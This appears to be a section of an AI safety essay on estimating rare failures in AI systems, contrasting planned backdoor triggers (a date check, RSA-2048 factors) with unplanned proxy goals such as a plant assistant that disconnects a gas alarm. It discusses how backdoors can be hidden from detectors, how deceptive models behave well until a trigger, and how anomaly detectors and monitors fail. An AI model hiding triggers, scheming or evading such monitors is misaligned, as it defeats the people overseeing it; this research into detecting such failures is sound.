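Two interpretations of a model's internals can fit all the evidence from familiar inputs equally well. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of a translation system that might be using a person's profession as a proxy for gender or using gender directly. Both interpretations hold up when researchers repeat the analysis, and researchers can choose between them only by testing unfamiliar inputs for which they predict different behavior. A sentence about a male nurse, for instance, might be such an input.

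Interpretation can help predict a model's behavior after a shift because testers who have an interpretation know which unfamiliar inputs to try. They still have to try those inputs to find out whether the interpretation is right. The paper proposes using internals in this way to design evaluations for a particular model's weaknesses. On the lava grid, the tree gave testers reason to try moving the goal away from the wall.

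This could help even with a change nobody has foreseen. Testers who suspected that the assistant responds to the alarm and ignores the gas could describe to it a plant with a silent leak and another with a loud alarm and no leak, without knowing anything about future tools. If it consistently preferred the plant with the silent leak, they would have good evidence that it has the wrong goal, though they still couldn't say how often that goal would cause a catastrophe. The method depends on testers having the right suspicion, and so far researchers have mostly formed such suspicions about models small enough to study thoroughly.

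### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A less ambitious approach would be for the model to detect unfamiliar situations and request help, so that nobody has to predict what it would do on its own. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) tests this on the CoinRun agent, which runs to the end of the level even when the coin is somewhere else. The agent could request help from a mentor, another agent that the researchers had trained on the shifted levels. Because the agent should request help sparingly, they compared how well it performed under each method when it requested help on the same share of time steps.

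The elaborate methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs did poorly. Simply requesting help after the agent had spent a while on a level without finishing it worked better. Methods that monitored the agent's internal state triggered a request for help only after the agent had made its mistake. The internal state did not seem to represent the coin at all, so those methods had very little to detect when the coin was moved.

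The simple rule works in CoinRun because running past the coin does no lasting harm and leaves time for the mentor to take over. It would not have helped with the chemical plant, because an assistant that disconnects the alarm on its first attempt never spends a long time failing and so would never ask for help.

A detector that monitors the agent's internal state can't detect a change in something the agent doesn't represent, such as the coin's position. But a researcher who established, on ordinary levels, that the agent doesn't represent the coin could predict that it would run past a coin in a new place.

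## Whether unplanned triggers are easier to estimate than planned ones

Unplanned triggers are probably much easier to estimate than planned ones when testers know roughly what change to look for. The CoinRun agent, for example, failed as soon as researchers moved the coin. By contrast, Hilton's imagined model, which changes its behavior once it believes the year is 2032, could pass thousands of tests with forged newspapers because each newspaper contains some detail it doesn't believe. When testers don't know what change to look for, planned triggers have the advantage that testers can look for the plan inside the system.

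### A trigger that nobody chose

A system that plans to defect can choose a signal its testers can't produce, such as the prime factors of RSA-2048. Ordinary changes in the world aren't chosen to be hard to reproduce. A new laboratory tool may be hard to foresee, but once somebody thinks of it, a tester can usually describe it in a prompt.

The Alignment Research Center has studied a mathematical game in which a defender tries to detect a backdoor, and the result depends on how the trigger is chosen. An attacker prepares an original function and a backdoored version that rarely differs from it on ordinary inputs but does differ on one trigger. The defender then receives either the original with a random input or the backdoored version with the trigger, and has to say which. If the attacker can choose the trigger freely, the defender can do no better than guess, because the attacker can take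 any two functions that rarely differ and use an input on which they do. If the trigger is instead a random input that the attacker learns only after fixing the original function, a defender with unlimited computing power can win almost every time, provided the two functions differ rarely enough. How rarely they must differ depends on the number of examples needed to learn such a function, which for a neural network is similar to its number of parameters.

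The defender wins by training several new models to imitate the suspect one, then flagging the input if the suspect model disagrees with most of the copies. Suppose each copy needs a billion training examples, and the original and backdoored functions differ on one input in a trillion. The chance that a copy's training data include any input where the functions differ is about one in 1,000, so nearly all the copies learn the original function and disagree with the suspect model on the trigger.

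An unplanned trigger resembles the random one, since nobody chose it to defeat a test. But copying probably wouldn't expose a proxy goal. The copies would learn from everyday outputs that fit the proxy goal and the intended goal equally well, so many of them could learn the proxy goal too and respond to the trigger as the suspect model does. The center similarly worries that a model trained from scratch may become deceptive for the same reasons as the old one.

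The center also proved, under certain cryptographic assumptions, that an attacker can hide a backdoor from any defender with realistic computing power by scrambling the circuit that contains it. No one deliberately scrambles a proxy goal in ordinary training, but the center points out that most trained networks are already largely unreadable to the people who study them, so the mechanism could be hard to find even if no one hid it.

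Another advantage when a model isn't scheming is that testers can ask it questions. They could ask the assistant that values quiet control rooms how it would handle a persistent alarm if it operated the plant's equipment. It might predict its own behavior badly, or give the answer that graders tend to like, but it wouldn't be trying to hide a plan.

Unplanned triggers may also be broad, whereas a deceptive model could make its trigger arbitrarily narrow. The model trained on poisoned fish recipes gave misaligned answers about both a fishing trip and the maritime industry, so testers didn't have to find one exact phrase. But this is only one experiment, and some other triggers that models acquired by generalization were much harder to guess.

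### No dormant check to find

Hilton hopes that an estimator would notice the branch in his model that checks whether it is 2032 yet, and that developers could then remove it. A proxy goal may have no such branch to remove. The plant assistant, for example, needs to compare noise levels to give useful advice.

That comparison runs every day, but its flaw is hard to recognize. A check for the year 2032 that leads to completely different behavior looks suspicious by itself, whereas a preference for quiet looks harmless until someone considers that the assistant could silence an alarm.

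A deceptive model behaves well in training because it has worked out that it should, so training has acted on its reasoning about when to cooperate. In the assistant's case, no training input combined its preference for quiet with the power to disconnect an alarm. Its weights may contain both the preference and knowledge of how alarms work, but these lead to harm only after a customer installs the tool, so an estimator would have to put them together itself.

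### Knowing as much as the model does

The Alignment Research Center doesn't expect to estimate every failure probability accurately, because for some functions probably no practical method can. It aims for estimates "competitive with the AI system or the training process", a standard it illustrates with logic puzzles.

Suppose a system acts catastrophically whenever its input solves a particular puzzle with 100 conditions, each of which fails for one in eight settings of its variables. If the puzzle is random, a sensible estimate of the chance that a random input solves it is (7/8)¹⁰⁰, or about 1.6 in a million. This estimate is correct on average over such puzzles, even if this one has no solution. If training had selected a puzzle that many inputs solve, the same estimate could be far too low. But the training process would then contain information about how it selected the puzzle, which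 an estimator with access to that process could use. The center hopes to start from an estimate that treats the whole model as random, then correct it using everything that went into making the model.

The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes how this might work. Whenever the model learns a fact during training, the estimator would add it to its own records. Suppose the model learns, before any human does, that certain chemicals improve refrigerators but ruin the ozone layer. The estimator would have that fact in its records too, and could detect a plan that relied on it. Arguments from cryptography suggest that nobody could extract all such facts from a finished model, so the center wants to record them as the model learns them.

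Matolcsi worked with the center for a year and still can't explain what it means for an estimator to know as much as the model. In one of the two readings he considers, the weights hold implicit probabilities, shaped by whatever helped the model perform well in training. He doesn't see what this would mean for a question such as how often ChatGPT would end a 100-word reply with a threat.

In the other reading, a scheming model has some estimate of how likely its signal is to appear, and developers want to obtain that estimate. Matolcsi finds this reading clearer, but says it brings the center back to the problem it started with. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a model that predicts what cameras will show. The model may contain the information that someone will tamper with the cameras even though the predicted images look fine, and developers need a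 way to get it to report the tampering. Matolcsi adds that a schemer's forecast would occur at the particular moment when it makes its plans, so he doesn't see how passing probability distributions through a network would recover it.

A model with a planned trigger has a forecast of that trigger, which an estimator could recover. Suppose a model is waiting for someone to publish the factors of RSA-2048 and assigns a 20 percent probability to this happening while it is in use. An estimator that recovered this figure would put the risk at about 20 percent, even though no test could set off the trigger. The plant assistant, whose trigger is unplanned, may have no forecast of getting control of the alarm.

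An estimator with the assistant's knowledge might still predict what would happen if a customer gave the assistant that control. If the estimator had recorded both the preference for quiet and the facts about alarms, it could work out that the assistant would disconnect an alarm. A model with broad knowledge might even have a reasonable idea of how companies adopt such tools, and if it wasn't scheming, it would have no motive to withhold that information. But this would help only with changes that someone could predict from the past.

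### Outputs that arise for the usual reasons

All these estimates require someone to choose an input distribution in advance. Mechanistic anomaly detection examines inputs as they arrive, so nobody has to foresee them. It tests whether a model is producing an output for the same reasons as on a trusted set of examples. In the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, Christiano distinguishes this from looking for unusual inputs. A model might process an unusual input in its normal way, or an ordinary input in an unusual way.

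The center's usual example is a diamond in a vault, watched by sensors. Mark Xu, a researcher at the center, described a version with two sensors in an interview with Filan (2023). Suppose a camera and a scale each report a diamond half the time in training. If their reports were unrelated, both would report one 25 percent of the time, but they do so 50 percent of the time because a real diamond sets off both.

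Both sensors might also malfunction at once, perhaps one time in a million. An explanation of the training data that left out this coincidence would still account for almost all of the data. But if a thief later tampers with both sensors, that explanation won't account for why they agree. The detector treats a new case as suspect when mechanisms that explain, say, 99.9 percent of the behavior in training fail to explain that case.

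A detector like this could also flag good behavior. If the AI built a wall for the first time to stop the thief, the diamond would be safe for a new reason. The center's tentative solution is to let each sensor's reading have any cause, and test only whether the two sensors agree for the usual reason. The diamond's presence still explains the agreement if a wall kept it in place, but not if the thief tampered with each sensor separately.

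Xu also applied the idea to a deceptive model that checks every day whether it is day 50. Part of the explanation for its good behavior in training is that the answer is always no. On day 50 the answer changes, so the explanation no longer holds and the detector raises an alarm, even if nobody knows what the model is about to do. The detector should not raise an alarm when a model uses the same method as before to add larger numbers than it has seen.

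Filan objected that reasoning can look the same if described generally enough. A model that always waits until it can take over, and then takes over, could be following one rule throughout. Xu called this an "extremely valid objection". He also acknowledged the opposite error, in which a model that had never seen the year 2024 might set off an alarm because of the date alone.

### Whether a proxy goal would count as usual

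The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* describes a search for methods that rely only on the assumption that sensor tampering is conceptually distinct from the normal mechanism. A proxy goal could violate this assumption. Christiano hopes that anomaly detection will catch deception and other failures on unfamiliar inputs, but his example is a model that suspects it is in a simulation and changes its predictions at key moments. That model starts to reason differently when it fails, while a model with a proxy goal may not. What follows is an inference from how these detectors are supposed to work, and no experiment described here has tested it.

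When the plant assistant first disconnects an alarm, it is still comparing its options by how much noise they leave, as it always has. A detector that monitored only how the assistant chooses actions could treat the disconnection like the addition of larger numbers and fail to flag it.

A detector that tracked why the results look good might do better. In training, the control room was quiet because the plant had no leak, but now it is quiet because the assistant has disconnected the alarm. This resembles the thief's tampering, and a detector could flag it for the same reason. But this works only if something in the system represents the difference. If the assistant predicts noise and has no internal representation of the gas, the detector may be unable to distinguish the two cases.

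The result also depends on what has changed. The cleaning robot wrongly believed throughout training that vacuuming destroys dirt. When it learns the truth, something that had always been constant changes, much as on day 50, so a detector has a good chance of detecting this. The laboratory advice that becomes dangerous once the population has lost its immunity is harder to catch, because the assistant's reasoning can be exactly the same as before, and comparing it with the old reasoning would then reveal no problem.

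False alarms are a particular problem for unplanned triggers. Xu explains that if inputs keep coming from the same distribution, a detector can flag every mechanism it hasn't seen before. With a million clean examples, it would raise a false alarm on about one input in a million, or 1,000 times in a billion requests. People could check each one and add the harmless mechanisms to an approved list. After a shift, the false alarm rate is no longer limited in this way, and a single new date could set off an alarm on every request. For deceptive models, Christiano thinks it may be acceptable to flag unfamiliar situations and give them extra oversight. This would also work for many unplanned triggers, provided someone has time to check before the assistant acts.

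Experiments so far have mostly used behavior that researchers planted. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained language models to behave normally on some inputs and abnormally on others, then tested several anomaly detectors. Some detectors worked very well on particular tasks, but none worked across all the models and tasks. The researchers thought the methods needed more work before being used in high-stakes settings.

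A newer paper, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, reports near-perfect detection on language models, including some trained to evade detectors that inspect their activations. Its method makes many small changes to a model's parameters and records how the loss on each input changes. If two inputs depend on the same mechanism, their losses should move together, so the method flags any input whose loss doesn't move with that of a trusted input. It also detects unfamiliar inputs, which could help with an unplanned trigger. But if the familiar noise comparison mostly determined the assistant's decision to disconnect an alarm, the loss on that decision might move with the loss on its ordinary advice, and the method would then not flag it.

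*Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* lists the shift between trusted and new data as one factor that may make detection harder, and proposes research on how much it matters. According to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, nobody has yet turned the hope behind anomaly detection into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and ARC is mostly working on other things.

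### Four models compared

Four invented models, two with planned triggers and two with unplanned ones, can show where a mechanism-based estimate would help. The comparison assumes an ideal estimator, one that correctly determines what the model and the catastrophe detector would do over D, although nobody has such an estimator for a language model.

The date model is a small version of Hilton's. It acts catastrophically if three details in a newspaper all indicate that the year is 2032. Testers choose each detail at random from 50 values, only one of which indicates 2032, so the probability of failure is (1/50)³, or 8 × 10⁻⁶. Testers who tried 10,000 random newspapers would see no failures about 92 percent of the time.

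The alarm model is the plant assistant. When testers change one detail of their requests so that the assistant controls the alarm, it causes a catastrophe in 60 percent of runs. The chance of seeing no catastrophe in ten such runs is about 1 in 10,000.

**The coincidence model** is the same assistant in safer plants. It causes a catastrophe only if it controls the alarm, the plant handles an odorless gas, and nobody is on duty to notice the leak. Each condition holds in one request in 100, and the conditions are independent under D, so the failure probability is one in a million. A sample of 10,000 random requests would include no failure 99 percent of the time.

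**The factor model** behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048. Random guesses would almost never produce them.

| Model | Trigger | Failure probability under D | 10,000 random samples | Importance sampling | Ideal mechanism-based estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Planned | 8 × 10⁻⁶ | Probably no failures | Works if a search finds the convincing details | 8 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Alarm | Unplanned | 0.6 | About 6,000 failures | Not needed | 0.6 |
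| Coincidence | Unplanned | 10⁻⁶ | Probably no failures | Works if testers suspect the three conditions | 10⁻⁶ |
| Factor | Planned | Below 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ | No failures | Returns zero | Below 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ |

The ideal estimator has its clearest advantage over sampling with planned triggers. Testers could still use sampling for the date model, since about 375,000 runs would give them a 95 percent chance of seeing a failure. But if the model checked eight details instead of three, sampling would be hopeless. For the factor model, the estimate over random guesses is correct but useless. If the estimator could instead handle a D restricted to documents that contain the factors, it would show that the model nearly always fails, which no sampler could do.

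For the alarm model, the only hard part is thinking of the detail to change. Once testers have done that, they can measure the failure rate without mechanism-based estimation. Such estimation might still explain why the assistant fails, which would help developers correct it.

### How much room the coincidence model leaves

The alarm model suggests a dilemma for mechanism-based estimation of unplanned triggers. If testers can write the change into D, they can probably find the failure by sampling. Otherwise, the trigger has little or no probability under D, so even a perfect estimate over D will be close to zero. The coincidence model seems to fall between these cases, because D includes the trigger but 10,000 samples would probably miss it.

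Testers can close most of that gap without looking inside the model. If they make each of the three conditions hold in half of their requests, all three will hold in one request in eight, and each failure will have an importance weight of (0.01/0.5)³, or 8 × 10⁻⁶. The estimate is again one in a million, and 800 runs would typically put it within about 10 percent of the true value.

Testers can find a failure that requires three conditions together without knowing which three matter. Suppose they list 30 possible novelties and, for each request, flip a coin to decide whether to include each one. After 100 requests, the chance that a particular three have never appeared together is (7/8)¹⁰⁰, or about 1.6 in a million. The list contains 4,060 combinations of three, so the chance that any of them is missing is less than one percent. If the other novelties don't prevent the harm, testers will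 almost certainly see the failure within 100 runs.

This approach is hard to apply to the date model because each of its details has 50 possible values, and testers can't make the convincing one more common without knowing which it is. The difference comes from the number of values, not directly from the planning. An ordinary proxy goal could also depend on three particular chemicals out of thousands, or on 20 novelties at once. If a coin toss decided whether each novelty appeared, all 20 would appear together in only about one in a million requests. A mechanism-based estimate would have an advantage in such cases, even though the trigger was unplanned.

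An ideal estimator could also help when D includes a novelty that no tester has noticed. For example, an AI system that writes test projects might mention automated laboratories in only one project in a million. The estimator would help mainly by pointing testers to the laboratories, since they could then write laboratory projects themselves and measure the failure rate by sampling.

How often the estimator would find a risk that sampling misses depends on how small a risk it can distinguish from false alarms. Suppose testers can do a million runs. If false alarms contribute 10⁻⁶ to the estimate, sampling will find most of the risks that the estimator can distinguish from them. If false alarms contribute only 10⁻¹², the estimator could find risks between 10⁻¹² and 10⁻⁶ that sampling would miss. The size of that range depends on the catastrophe detector as well as the estimator.

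Even an ideal estimator could give a poor forecast for the coincidence model, because the three conditions, like Matolcsi's three rare properties, might not be independent in deployment. A company that automates a plant may give the assistant control of the alarm and send the night staff home on the same day. Neither analyzing the assistant nor sampling from the old D would reveal this.
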